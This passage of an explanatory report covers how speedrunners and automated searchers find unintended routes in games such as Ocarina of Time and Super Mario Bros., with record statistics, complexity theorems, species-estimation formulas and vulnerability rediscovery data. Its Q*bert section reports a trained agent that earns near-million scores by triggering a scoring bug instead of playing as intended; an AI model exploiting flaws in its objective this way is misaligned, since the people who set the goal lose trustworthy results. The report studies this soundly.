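| Average miss | 0.768% | 0.591% |
| Measure that gives large misses more weight | 3.332% | 3.203% |

The average error fell by almost a quarter, but the second measure fell by only about 4%. A few very large improvements dominate that measure, and every model that Erdil and Sevilla tried predicted them poorly. In a separate test, they added a model of when new records are set and forecast the record eight weeks ahead, and the error on the second measure fell from 3.99% to 3.17%.

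The model therefore predicts steady improvements to a known route, but is much less informative about the arrival of a new one. Its random error does allow for surprises. When the typical improvement is 1%, 95% of improvements should lie between roughly 0.14% and 7%. Erdil and Sevilla also estimate that about one improvement in 50 should be ten times the recent size, but this estimate is for machine-learning benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models.

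Erdil and Sevilla treat a lasting change of pace separately, and call it a trend break when slow progress suddenly becomes faster. They found trend breaks in a few of the 25 categories, too few to model, and no category appeared to have more than one. Ocarina of Time is therefore unusual, since its record broke away from its earlier trend in 2008, 2012 and 2020. A reader who knew only the famous cases would expect sudden drops far more often than Erdil and Sevilla found them. Their sample also over-represents progress, because a category where nobody found anything would not have collected 50 records.

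In the data, the wait between records stays about the same or lengthens slowly. Erdil and Sevilla prove that it would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record if every attempt were a random draw from a fixed range of possible times. A record in the best 10% of attempts would then take about ten more attempts to beat, and the new record would on average be in the best 5%, which would take about twenty.

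So players are not drawing from a fixed pool at a constant rate. More people may be making attempts, players may be improving, or new tricks may keep changing what a good attempt looks like. Records alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What a record time misses

Record times measure hidden routes only indirectly, partly because they exclude any route slower than the best one known. Digitec's *World record in 'Super Mario Bros.'* reports that in June 2026 Lekukie came within six frames of the tool-assisted run that players treat as the human limit. Bailey's *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record he's been chasing* dates Niftski's record, two frames short of that limit, to Halloween. The code-execution route emerged the same year but is slower than normal play, so it doesn't appear on a graph of record times, where the game looks finished.

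Because of rules, a record can also drop long after the discovery behind it. Ray notes that someone described a way to duplicate bottles in Ocarina of Time as early as 1999, and that early players already knew how to skip the trials in the final castle by blasting themselves through a wall. Twin Galaxies, then the authority on world records, banned both. The record improved years later, when the community changed its mind about glitches.

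Run times also depend on timing conventions. Speed Demos Archive lists Cosmo Wright's 2014 run as 15:22 but notes that the Zelda community times it at 18:10. That difference of 2 minutes 48 seconds is larger than the whole improvement between December 2013 and July 2019. Runners also saved minutes by switching to the Japanese version, which has quicker text, without discovering anything new about how to reach the ending.

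A dated list of tricks is a better measure. ZeldaSpeedRuns keeps one for Twilight Princess HD, a later Zelda game, that records who found each trick, when, and roughly how much time it saved. One entry credits MrMrMen with finding, on 27 August 2018, a way to skip a boss fight, which led to a route about seven and a half minutes faster. Even a list like this includes only tricks that someone found and thought worth recording.

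### Where the finds come from

Some discoveries began by accident. In 2017 a player called Dannyb was experimenting with a glitch that loads copies of a room on top of each other. He had made many copies of the central room in Dodongo's Cavern, the second dungeon in Ocarina of Time, when the game crashed at one spot on a bridge. He posted a video, but for years nobody could explain the crash.

*Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina* (Scott, 2024) describes how Natalyahasdied worked out in 2024 that the copies were corrupting memory. The game stores the solid surfaces of moving objects in a limited area of memory, and if too many load at once, their data overflows into the data for the room. This can turn part of the floor into an exit. MrCheeze worked out which values lead to which exits, and Dannyb confirmed that a player could drop through the cavern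 floor into the collapsing tower near the end of the game.

This route replaced the wrong warp from the Deku Tree, which players had used since 2012. It belongs to a category that requires the player to defeat the final boss and bans stale reference manipulation, the flaw behind code execution in this game. The category's record fell from 12:57 to 10:52 in about a month. It was the game's most competitive category, with 1,135 recorded runners, yet the clue had been in a public video for seven years. The 2025 crash in The Lost Levels had a similar history, except that players recognised its value within weeks.

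**Reading the program's data.** The route that Dannyb's replaced also began with an oddity. On 19 February 2012 ChristianF23 posted a video showing how to skip the cutscenes at the end of dungeons, and players noticed that doing this in the Fire Temple sent them to the Forest Temple. GamePro attributes the discovery of wrong warping to pure chance. But the step that mattered most for the record was deliberate. According to Ray, players looked through the game's numbered list of areas and saw that the collapsing tower came straight after the Deku Tree. This let them predict the warp before anyone had done it, and by April it had cut almost 12 minutes from the record.

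**Transfer from a related game.** Kotaku Australia reports that the flaw behind the 2020 records also gave Majora's Mask players a long-wanted warp to the moon, where that game ends. The two games share much of their code, so a flaw in one is a reason to check the other.

Players were still finding glitches in 2026. GamesRadar+'s *After 28 years, new Zelda* article describes one in which using a bottled item just as an attack is ending changes how much damage the attack does. It lets the player beat two bosses without the weapons they normally require, and it works in Majora's Mask too. A remake can also keep a weakness from the original. MeNow's *Zelda Ocarina of Time remake* describes a run of the Switch 2 version, released on 5 November 2026. The player, Linkus7, leaves three of the adult dungeons unfinished because the remake checks for only the Shadow and Spirit medallions, the same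 two that the 2006 route relied on in the original.

Players could exploit the 2019 boomerang glitch in Ocarina of Time, but not its 2007 forerunner, because they had better tools by then. According to TASVideos, Glitches0and0stuff used the 2019 glitch to change the contents of a chest within two weeks of reporting it. In Digital Trends' *How Zelda* feature, the runner Savestate says that the community has built programs that display how the game arranges its memory and simulate other arrangements. Players can use these programs to search for a useful arrangement before trying it in the game.

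**A new objective.** The A-button challenge in Super Mario 64 asks players to collect stars, or finish the game, with as few presses of the jump button as possible. Time doesn't count. In a January 2016 video, Scott Buchanan, known as pannenkoek2012, explained how to collect the star Watch for Rolling Rocks with what players call half a press. The player presses the button before entering the level and keeps holding it, so Mario can use the held button inside without a new press.

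Mario then reaches the star through parallel universes, after building up speed for 12 hours, which is too long for a speedrun. The flaw in the collision test had been in the game since 1996, but it only became worth exploring in this way once a player stopped caring about time.

The challenge also produced a route that depends on Nintendo's emulated version for the Wii. That version rounds numbers slightly differently, so some platforms in one of the Bowser levels drift slowly upwards. After about three days, they are high enough for Mario to continue without jumping. Like other routes that depend on an emulator's errors, this one doesn't count for the original game.

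Restricting the rules can have a similar effect to changing the goal. The ban on stale reference manipulation kept more than a thousand players working on a category that code execution would otherwise have made pointless, and their work led to the 2024 route through the floor. The 2026 damage glitch doesn't help in any%. In posts reported by GamesRadar+, the runner ZFG said it helps most in randomizers, which are modified versions of the game that shuffle the items, and in a category that bans wrong warps.

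Most of the large finds needed two or three of these origins in turn. Players chose which finds to write about, so these examples show that each origin is possible, but not how common it is.

### Donkey Kong's last screen

Nintendo's arcade game Donkey Kong came out in 1981, four years before Super Mario Bros. It has no ending, and the levels repeat with less and less room for error. At level 22 a fault in the timer stops the player. The program works out the starting time by multiplying the level number by 10 and adding 40:

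22 × 10 + 40 = 260

A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so the number wraps round to 4. Mario dies when time runs out after a few seconds, long before he can climb to the top in the normal way. Players call this the kill screen. For decades they treated it as the end of the game, and the best of them competed for the highest score they could get before reaching it.

In 2025 Kosmic, who also worked on the Super Mario Bros. exploit, got past that screen in a tool-assisted run. He used a glitch in Mario's ladder movement that needs joystick movements faster and more exact than a person can make. The timer fault was still there. The old belief was correct for a player who climbs the ladders normally, but nobody had shown there was no other way up.

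The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The game has no ending, so getting past the screen isn't strictly an unintended route. It also hasn't changed what people can do at an arcade machine. But the case shows that a well-known limit in a very small, very old game can rest on an assumption nobody has checked.

### Plateaus and searches that found nothing

Other evidence suggests that discoveries do stop, at least for long periods. The wrong warp from the Deku Tree was the fastest way to finish Ocarina of Time from April 2012 to January 2020. Some of the best glitch hunters were studying the game during those years, but nobody found a faster basic route. The main new trick was a quicker way to get the bottle that the warp needs. Lloyd (2015), in *Jodenstone Sets New OoT Speedrun Record, Completes Game in Under 18 Minutes*, describes players refining the route around a new trick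 and practising all weekend, which produced a record of 17:55, eight seconds better than the last one. Players called the warp Ganondoor, and the notes on TASVideos begin with the admission that "we all thought Ganondoor would remain the fastest way".

Super Mario Bros. has an even longer plateau. HappyLee's tool-assisted run of 4:54.032, from January 2011, is still the fastest. People who make these runs can try any input on any frame and read the game's complete program. In more than fifteen years they have not found a way to save a single frame, even though the code-execution route shows that the game still had something to find.

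In 2020, arbitrary code execution ended a plateau in the any% record for Ocarina of Time, which shows that a record can level off before all the routes have been found. A late find like this doesn't prove that many more remain. The record settled again afterward, improving by about seven seconds between October 2022 and October 2024.

It is unclear how much searching produced no result. Players celebrate a find with a video and a new record, but have little reason to write up a month of failure. Two failures are on record because they appear in the notes to runs that succeeded. threecreepio spent months trying to turn an enemy in the Minus World into a glitched one. The makers of the Ocarina of Time code-execution run used simulation tools to look for a way to avoid collecting two inconvenient rupees. They found no set-up that worked, then checked two later versions of the game without success.

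Leaderboards record finished runs but not hours spent searching, so nobody can say whether an hour of searching turns up more or less in 2026 than it did in 2006. A steady supply of discoveries could come from a game that is still full of hidden routes, or from more people with better tools finding the last few. Records are poorest for games where a serious search found nothing, because there is no discovery to report and often not even a second world record.

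## What can be estimated about routes not yet found

The dates of past discoveries can't show how many hidden routes a game still contains. In principle, someone could count them by checking everything a player can do. Failing that, a statistician could try to estimate the number from the routes found so far, much as ecologists estimate how many insect species they have missed in a forest. Both results would depend on what counts as one route.

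### Input lists, mechanisms and flaws

This report defines an unintended route as a sequence of inputs, so a count of routes would include vast numbers of sequences that no player would regard as separate discoveries. Suppose a run of Ocarina of Time contains 1,000 frames on which pressing a particular button makes no difference. The player can press it or not on each of those frames, so 2^1,000 input sequences, or about 10^301, produce the same run.

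Players tend to count mechanisms, meaning tricks one player could explain to another, while a programmer would be more likely to count flaws in the code. The six wrong warps worked out earlier for Ocarina of Time all rely on one flaw, an addition whose result the program doesn't check.

| What is counted | Number for these wrong warps |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the code | 1 |
| Mechanisms | 6 |
| Input lists, if one button is idle for 1,000 frames | at least 10^301 |

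There is no fixed ratio between the numbers of flaws, mechanisms and routes. Players have exploited a single flaw, the faulty search for a free enemy slot, through a glitched Koopa in The Lost Levels and through the player's state in Super Mario Bros. The Super Mario Bros. route also needs a second flaw, which makes the program read past the end of a jump table. Code execution makes even mechanisms hard to count, since a 256-byte payload can take more than 10^616 forms.

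Whether it is more useful to count flaws or mechanisms depends on the purpose. Someone repairing a game should look for flaws. Nintendo, for example, stopped the Minus World warp by correcting the pipe's destination rather than removing bricks. Mechanisms are more useful for estimating whether players will find another way to the ending.

### Why nobody can check everything

A complete search starts from the console's initial state and works out every state that the 256 button combinations can lead to on the next frame. It then does the same for each new state, skipping any it has already seen, until no new ones appear. Because the console has finite memory, the search must eventually stop, and by then it will have found every state a player can reach, including any in which the ending plays. Whether a route exists on a given cartridge is therefore decidable, meaning that some procedure is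 certain to find the answer.

There are too many states to check them all in practice. An NES's working memory alone has 2^16,384 possible states, or about 10^4,932, and the graphics chip's memory adds more. A computer that had checked 10^18 states per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10^35. The reachable states may be a tiny fraction of the total in some games, but not in those where a player can run a loader.

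Searching through input lists instead of states would take even longer. A five-minute run at 60 frames per second has 18,000 frames, which allows 256^18,000 lists, or about 10^43,348. Using a second controller, as the Lost Levels run does, doubles the exponent. There are so many more lists than memory states that most of the search would revisit the same states.

Complete searches work on small pieces of a game. Four buttons over five frames allow about a million combinations, which a script can test, but ten frames allow about a trillion. OnehundredthCoin was able to test all 256 values for the squid's height only because other people had already reduced the problem to one byte.

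### What the hardness theorems cover

A cleverer method might find the answer without visiting every state. Computer scientists have proved limits on such methods for generalised games, in which levels can be any size. They call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the level's size.

*Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues, 2015; first version 2012) proves that deciding whether a player can get from the start of a level to its goal is NP-hard for several Mario games and for generalised versions of Donkey Kong Country, Zelda, Metroid and Pokémon. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also yield fast methods for a large family of famous problems that nobody has found a way to solve quickly.

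The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a level. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each naming three conditions, at least one of which must hold. For every variable, the player must choose between two one-way paths. Each path leads past the clauses that the choice satisfies, and the player unlocks them on the way. At the end, the player must walk through all the clauses, which is possible only if every one is unlocked. So a quick method for telling whether such levels can be completed would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

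This theorem describes how hard it is to find intended routes, not hidden ones. Aloupis and colleagues assume that the game follows the rules its developers intended, and they exclude major glitches as "artifacts of imperfect implementation". One example they exclude is a run that uses a glitch to end Super Mario World in under three minutes.

*Super Mario Bros. Is Harder/Easier than We Thought* (Demaine, Viglietta and Williams, 2016) shows that the earlier hardness proof for Super Mario Bros. fails if Mario can use known glitches, such as walking through walls. The paper gives a new proof that holds even with those glitches and establishes a stronger result, that generalised Super Mario Bros. is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof uses an enemy's position to record whether a door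 is open, and Mario can bump the enemy from one side to the other by hitting the block under it.

That result needs a screen as large as the level, or a game that keeps track of enemies after they leave the screen, which the real game doesn't do. The same researchers found that when the screen has a fixed size, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether Mario can finish a level, or even the whole game. It does this by mapping every possible situation on the screen and searching for the shortest path to the flagpole.

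Polynomial time can still be far too long. The game records positions to a sixteenth of a pixel, which gives about 17 million positions on a screen 256 pixels square. If six objects could each be at any of these positions, there would be about 10^43 arrangements, not counting their speeds. The model also treats the level as read-only and covers only glitches known in 2016, so it excludes a player rewriting the program on the disk version.

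Two papers from 2024 extended the results to later games. *PSPACE-Hard 2D Super Mario Games* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 two-dimensional Mario games. Fourteen of them, including the original, are now known to be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The researchers could prove only NP-hardness for the other two, Super Mario Land and Super Mario Run, because they could not build a working door.

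Demaine, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels*, went further and showed that some Mario games are undecidable, meaning no procedure can correctly determine for every level whether it can be completed. They used the number of Goombas in one place as a counter. Mario can add a Goomba, remove one, or take a path that is open only when there are none, and a machine with a few such counters can carry out any computation. A computer can still try every sequence of inputs in turn, and it will eventually find a solution if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever without establishing that the level is impossible.

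| Result | Games | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hard (2012) | Super Mario Bros. 1–3, The Lost Levels, Super Mario World and others | Levels of any size, no major glitches |
| PSPACE-complete (2016) | Super Mario Bros. | Levels of any size, with a screen to match or a game that remembers what leaves it |
| Polynomial time (2016) | Super Mario Bros. | Levels of any size, fixed screen, game forgets what leaves it |
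| PSPACE-hard (by 2024) | 14 of 16 two-dimensional Mario games | Levels of any size, usually a screen to match, very long or no time limit |
| Undecidable (2024) | New Super Mario Bros. series, Super Mario Maker 1 and 2 | Unlimited enemies, very long or no time limit |

Researchers fitted a complete computer into a single screen of New Super Mario Bros. Wii, but it works only if they remove the game's timer and its rule that pipes stop producing Goombas when eight are on the screen. That rule means a counter on the real console can't grow without end. Counters in cartridge games can't either, because every cartridge has finite memory.

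These theorems are about the hardest levels that somebody could build in generalised versions of the games. They don't show that a particular released game is hard to search or contains a hidden route, and Nintendo's own levels may be much easier. For some of the generalised games, no checking tool can take any level and always give a correct answer. For the others, which are hard but solvable, no tool can always do so quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

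### Estimating the unseen from repeat finds

Ecologists can't catch every insect in a forest either. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) cites a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from less than half a hectare of rainforest and found 6,144 species. To estimate how many species they have missed, ecologists look at the rarest ones in the sample. The more species they have caught only once, the more they have probably missed.

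*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same statistics to fuzzing. It treats each test input as a captured insect, and what the program does with that input, such as following a certain path or crashing, as the insect's species. For glitches, each player's report would be an insect, and the glitch reported would be its species.

Let n be the number of reports, f1 the number of glitches that appear in exactly one report, and f2 the number that appear in exactly two. The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next report describes a glitch nobody has reported before, is:

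discovery probability ≈ f1 / n

To see why, consider what would have happened if any one of the n reports had arrived last. It would have revealed a new glitch only if no other report described the same one, which is true of f1 of the n reports.

A second formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound for the number of unseen glitches:

unseen glitches ≥ about f1² / (2 × f2)

Here is an invented example. Players send in 200 reports of glitches in some game. Sixty glitches appear once and 15 appear twice, and the remaining reports describe glitches that appear more often. The estimates are:

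60 / 200 = 0.30

60² / (2 × 15) = 3,600 / 30 = 120

So the next report has about a 30% chance of describing a new glitch, and at least about 120 glitches remain unseen. If there are exactly 120, each has on average a 1 in 400 chance of appearing in the next report, so it isn't surprising that none appeared in the 200 reports so far.

Böhme also gives a formula for predicting future discoveries. In this example, another 200 reports should reveal about 47 of the 120 unseen glitches and lower the discovery probability to about 0.18. A tester can use this forecast to decide whether to keep testing.

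The lower bound is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If 10 glitches rather than 15 had appeared twice, it would be 180. It also depends on the unit of counting. If six players each report a different wrong warp in Ocarina of Time, counting mechanisms adds six to f1, but counting flaws adds nothing because all six reports involve the same flaw.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can extrapolate from tested to untested behaviour. Böhme quotes John Rushby, who argued in 1992 that an engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it behaves under loads in between, because physical behaviour is continuous. But a program can work perfectly for one input and fail for the next. Böhme replies that the ecological formulas don't assume continuity, since they use only how often each behaviour occurs. He concedes that a programmer could easily write a program with a branch that almost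 no input reaches, but argues that typical programs are not like that.

Böhme tested the approach by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates he examined were reasonably accurate and improved as the runs got longer, even though AFL's trials are not independent, since it concentrates on inputs that resemble its earlier successes.

### Why glitch hunting breaks the assumptions

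The formulas assume that every report is an independent draw from the same source. Glitch reports are far from meeting this assumption, and some of the resulting errors raise the estimates while others lower them.

Publication makes the number of unseen glitches look too high. When a player posts a video of a new trick, other players learn it from the video instead of finding it independently and reporting it as new, so almost every glitch counts as seen once. The Super Mario Wiki lists that Forward and colleagues used contain 237 glitches across four games. If each entry counts as one report, f1 and n are both 237 and the discovery probability is 1, which would mean that every further report reveals a new glitch. Böhme's variant of the second formula for cases where f2 is 0, f1 × (f1 − 1) / 2, gives 27,966 unseen glitches, but only because of how people compile a wiki.

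Directed searching can make the estimate too low, because players share methods and concentrate on places where they expect to save time. If ten players all try to clip through the same doors and keep finding the same few clips, f1 falls and the game seems exhausted, even though nobody has looked at the graphics chip. Böhme mentions a similar difficulty with species that live only on remote islands. In software, the equivalent is behaviour that appears only after a very specific input, such as code execution in Super Mario Bros.

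The process that produces glitch reports also changes over time, because searchers remember earlier attempts and new tools make different glitches likely from one year to the next. Save states don't prevent this. They let a searcher start every attempt from the same situation, which is Böhme's remedy for programs that carry something over from one test to the next, but they don't reset the searcher's memory or tools.

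Searchers must also recognise what they find. Böhme warns that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of fault the tester can detect. A count made in 2020 would have recorded Dannyb's find in Dodongo's Cavern as a crash, if at all, because nobody yet knew what it could lead to.

A usable estimate would require several groups to search the same game without sharing results and to log everything they found, even if another group had found it first. Speedrunners have good reason not to work this way, because they make progress by building on one another's discoveries.

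### What a failed search can rule out

Often the searcher has found nothing, so f1 is 0 and the Good-Turing estimate is also 0. Taken literally, this would mean that further searching is pointless after a single failure. A tester can avoid this problem by counting something more common than the target. If the tester treats every new path through the program as a species, and every error as a new species, the chance of finding an error on the next trial can't be greater than the chance of finding any new species.

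A simpler approach is the rule of three. If each trial succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n failures, a searcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

p < about 3 / n

After 3,000 failures, for example, the success rate is probably below one in 1,000.

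The p in this formula depends on the search method as well as the game. Suppose a route requires exact button combinations on 20 consecutive frames. A program that presses buttons at random has a chance of about one in 10^48 of entering them on any attempt. If it failed a billion times, the upper bound of three in a billion would be correct for that program. But a player who had worked out the 20 combinations by reading the disassembly could enter them in an emulator on the first attempt.

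threecreepio's search of the Minus World shows the same thing on a human scale. Suppose that between April and October 2025 threecreepio had tested 3,000 random arrangements of enemies in the first quest. The rule would have given a low success rate for arrangements of that kind. It would have given no information about the second quest, where the solution lay, because none of the trials came from there.

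The bound can be weak even for people who search in the same way, if there are enough of them. After 10,000 failures, the chance of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as 0.03%, so a community that makes a million more attempts of the same kind could succeed up to 300 times without contradicting the earlier result.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Security researchers have better data on rediscovery, because companies keep records when two people independently report the same vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider manipulate a program. Rediscovery matters to governments that keep vulnerabilities secret for their own use, since someone else may find and exploit them too.

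The overlap between separate searches can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search a program separately, each finds 40 flaws, and five are on both lists. The second team found one in eight of the first team's flaws, so if it also found one in eight of all the flaws, the program has about 320. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much easier, both teams will tend to find those, and the true total will be higher.

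*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reviews early measurements of the share of vulnerabilities that are found more than once. In 2005, Andy Ozment found a rate just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, and in 2013 Finifter and colleagues found 4.6% for the Chrome browser. Herr and colleagues then collected serious vulnerabilities from four pieces of software and found an overall rate of 12.7%. OpenSSL, a library for encrypted communication, had only two repeat finds among 57 vulnerabilities.

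In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private collection of vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not yet know about. According to CyberScoop, they estimated that outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. In a blog post, hboeck objects that nobody could calculate such a rate without knowing every vulnerability everyone else had found. The study could count only the finds that became public, so the true rates may be higher.

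The largest of these studies, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), examined 25,358 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. It separated stable releases, which the public uses, from development releases, which mostly testers use.

| Study | Software | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
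| Ozment, 2005 | Microsoft products | just under 8% |
| Finifter and colleagues, 2013 | Chrome | 4.6% |
| Ablon and Bogart, 2017 | Private collection | 5.7% after a year, 40% after 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Android | 21.9% |
| Atefi and colleagues, 2023 | Chromium | 8.63% stable, 4.26% development |
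| Atefi and colleagues, 2023 | Firefox | 9.27% stable, 12.37% development |

Part of the variation comes from definitions. Slides for a 2017 talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, 2017), give a Chrome rate of 6.2%, while the October revision of *Taking Stock* gives 10.8%. For that revision, Herr and colleagues rechecked the Chrome records by hand, because some apparent repeats were a single person, or Google's own testing system, finding the same flaw twice.

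Most of the studies also have the same problem as glitch lists. Once a company publishes and repairs a flaw, hardly anyone has a reason to report it again, so researchers can observe rediscovery only in the weeks or months before then. In the Chrome data from Herr and colleagues, 195 of 1,798 vulnerabilities had at least one repeat report, and the other 1,603 were reported only once. Chao's formula then gives at least 1,603² / (2 × 195), or about 6,600, unseen vulnerabilities. But many of the 1,603 might have been reported again if Google had left them unrepaired for longer, and the program changed throughout the eight years of data.

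The slides give two possible explanations for a low rate of repeat finds. A program may contain so many vulnerabilities that two searchers seldom find the same one, or the vulnerabilities may be hard to find. Likewise, a game could have few repeat finds because it has many glitches or because few people know how to look for them.

Atefi and colleagues found that repeat reports of a vulnerability cluster in the first few days after the original report and then tail off slowly. They infer that a limited pool of vulnerabilities can be found quickly, while others "may remain hidden for long". The bursts and plateaus in the Ocarina of Time record look roughly similar.

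Atefi and colleagues also found that companies' own security teams and outside researchers reported significantly different types of vulnerability in both Chromium and Firefox. The types that attackers exploited were different again, although Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 exploited vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, which rarely appeared in outside researchers' reports.

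## What automated search and AI agents have found

In the security data, people who searched in different ways tended to find different flaws. An automated search might therefore turn up glitches that players have missed. People have built several kinds of automated searcher for games, and they differ in the information they use, the points they can return to and the inputs they try:

| Searcher | Information available | Where an attempt can start | What it tries |
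|---|---|---|---|
| Person with TAS tools | Screen, memory values, disassembly | Any saved frame | Inputs that test a hunch, sometimes with a script |
| Random input generator | None, unless someone adds a test of the result | Any saved frame | Random buttons |
| Reinforcement learner | Usually the screen and the score | Usually the start of the game | Variations on whatever has scored well |
| Language-model agent that reads code | Code, and the output of programs it runs | Any point its tools can restore | Ideas based on the code and on earlier results |

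A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a number, such as a game's score. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on large amounts of text. An agent built on one can also run commands and read the results.

People can also remember tricks that have no use yet. In 2018, HappyLee thought of a wall clip for the last level of The Lost Levels, but it reached the next pipe at exactly the same time as the usual route, so it went unused until the 2026 run by HappyLee and colleagues. In *Your glitch discoveries*, a TASVideos thread, another maker of tool-assisted runs recalls finding a glitch in Super Mario Land by chance. The glitch became useful only in a later run, where it saved about a second.

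### Random buttons

Glitch hunters seldom use fuzzing, as Forward and colleagues note, but a few have tried it. IdeaMagnate, in *fuzz testing for finding glitches*, describes feeding random data as controller input into Pulseman, a Sega platform game. The character soon jumped through a diagonal in a way IdeaMagnate hadn't thought possible. IdeaMagnate then modified an emulator to let the user set a probability for each button. The modified emulator produced part of a movement glitch and what IdeaMagnate calls a new glitch, a jump about 16 pixels higher than normal.

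Random input works well for finding a trick like this because the trick takes only a few button presses and its effect is visible at once. A search for longer tricks needs some way to build on partial success.

Antithesis, a company that sells automated software testing, set its system to play The Legend of Zelda (1986). With purely random input, the system would have spent too much of its time near the starting screen, so it saved promising states and continued from those. The company's engineers defined what counted as promising, including each new region of 16 by 16 pixels, each room with and without bombs, and situations where Link had done the most damage. They also listed 25 sub-goals, such as getting the whistle from the fifth dungeon.

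Antithesis's system finished a Zelda game and found glitches on the way, although the engineers weren't looking for any. Speedrunners already used two of them, block clipping and a trick called khananakey. Another put Link inside the status display, which doesn't help in a speedrun. In a separate experiment, the system reached the Minus World in Super Mario Bros.

The engineers' hints also narrowed the search. By their count, a player can finish the first eight dungeons in about 5,040 orders, but they let the system try only one. They acknowledge that it could therefore miss a bug that appears only when a player finishes the third dungeon before the second. Sub-goals make a long game searchable, but they can also keep the search close to the route the engineers had in mind.

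### The Q\*bert bug

The best-known case of a learning program finding a glitch comes from the Atari 2600 version of Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a program to play it and seven other Atari games using an evolution strategy. They distinguish this method from standard reinforcement learning, although both learn from the screen and the score.

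The program was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. Its input was the last four processed screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It chose a joystick action, and the game repeated that action for four frames before the next choice. In each round of training, the researchers made 798 copies of the network, changed each one at random and played a game with it. They then combined the changes from the 50 copies with the highest scores:

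new network = old network + σ × (w1 × ε1 + w2 × ε2 + … + w50 × ε50)

Here ε1 is the random change in the best copy, ε2 the change in the next best, and so on. The number σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights w add up to 1. The best copy gets about 8% of the weight and the fiftieth almost none. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so it favours behaviour that earns points through a bug in the same way as it favours good play.

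The researchers trained the network three times, for ten hours each on 400 processors. They then played 30 games with each final network, starting each game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. For comparison, they did the same with their own rebuilt version of a more specialised method from OpenAI.

| Training run | Average score, simple method | Average score, OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
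| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

In the best run, the network got a low score in 22 of the 30 games. In the other eight, the bug worked and the score came close to a million before the researchers' time limit. Those eight games are enough to explain the run's average, since 8 × 1,000,000 / 30 is about 267,000. The network was the same in all 30 games, so the starting conditions determined whether the trick worked, much as the timing of power-on does for code execution in Super Mario Bros.

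To trigger the bug, the agent finishes the first level and then jumps around, seemingly at random. The game doesn't advance to the next round, but the cubes start to blink and the agent gains points rapidly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that this happens "for a reason unknown to us". They also describe another strategy, where the agent jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is right beside it. The enemy follows and dies, which earns the agent enough points for another life, and the agent repeats this.

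BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have found these tricks. Some players disagreed. In the forum thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018), Mr SQL recalled seeing the blinking mode once on a real console without knowing the cause. A player in *Qbert infinite points* (2018) had encountered the bug often enough to recognise it, though never reliably, and linked it to moving the joystick while the game counts up the end-of-level bonus. Both accounts are memories shared after the news broke, so they cast doubt on the claim of novelty but do not settle it.

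The reference site Atari Compendium reports evidence against another poster's suspicion that the emulator was faulty. When someone repeated the agent's moves on a real cartridge and console, the glitched round appeared there too, but then a red Coily arrived and the game moved on normally. The same thing happened in the emulator Stella. The site attributes the difference from the agent's run to a slight pause before the first jump after the level.

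In 2020, ChildOfCv proposed a cause in LS650's thread. The timer for the end-of-level bonus comes directly after a list of horizontal positions in memory. If Coily ends up one row below the pyramid, the program writes his position past the end of the list and into the timer, which then never reaches zero. This would be an out-of-bounds write, like the one in The Lost Levels. ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not reproduced it. The agent didn't need an explanation to exploit the bug, because doing so immediately raised its score.

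### Speedrunning agents in Celeste

In *We Call This Controller Skip*, Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) tried automated search on a trick that speedrunners already use. They used a modified version of Celeste Tech Training, a game for practising techniques from the 2015 platform game Celeste Classic. Celeste Classic was made for PICO-8, a software imitation of an old console.

Their target was the spike jump. Spikes kill the player only if the player is moving towards them, so the player can jump up through them from below and touch the floor. This restores the mid-air dash, and the player can then jump and dash across the pit.

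The researchers first built a virtual controller into the practice game and programmed the spike jump by hand. This worked, but they could not add save states from inside PICO-8. They then switched to Celia, a tool for making tool-assisted runs, and wrote a script that generated random input files, replayed them from the start of a test level and scored the results. The script rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of runs.

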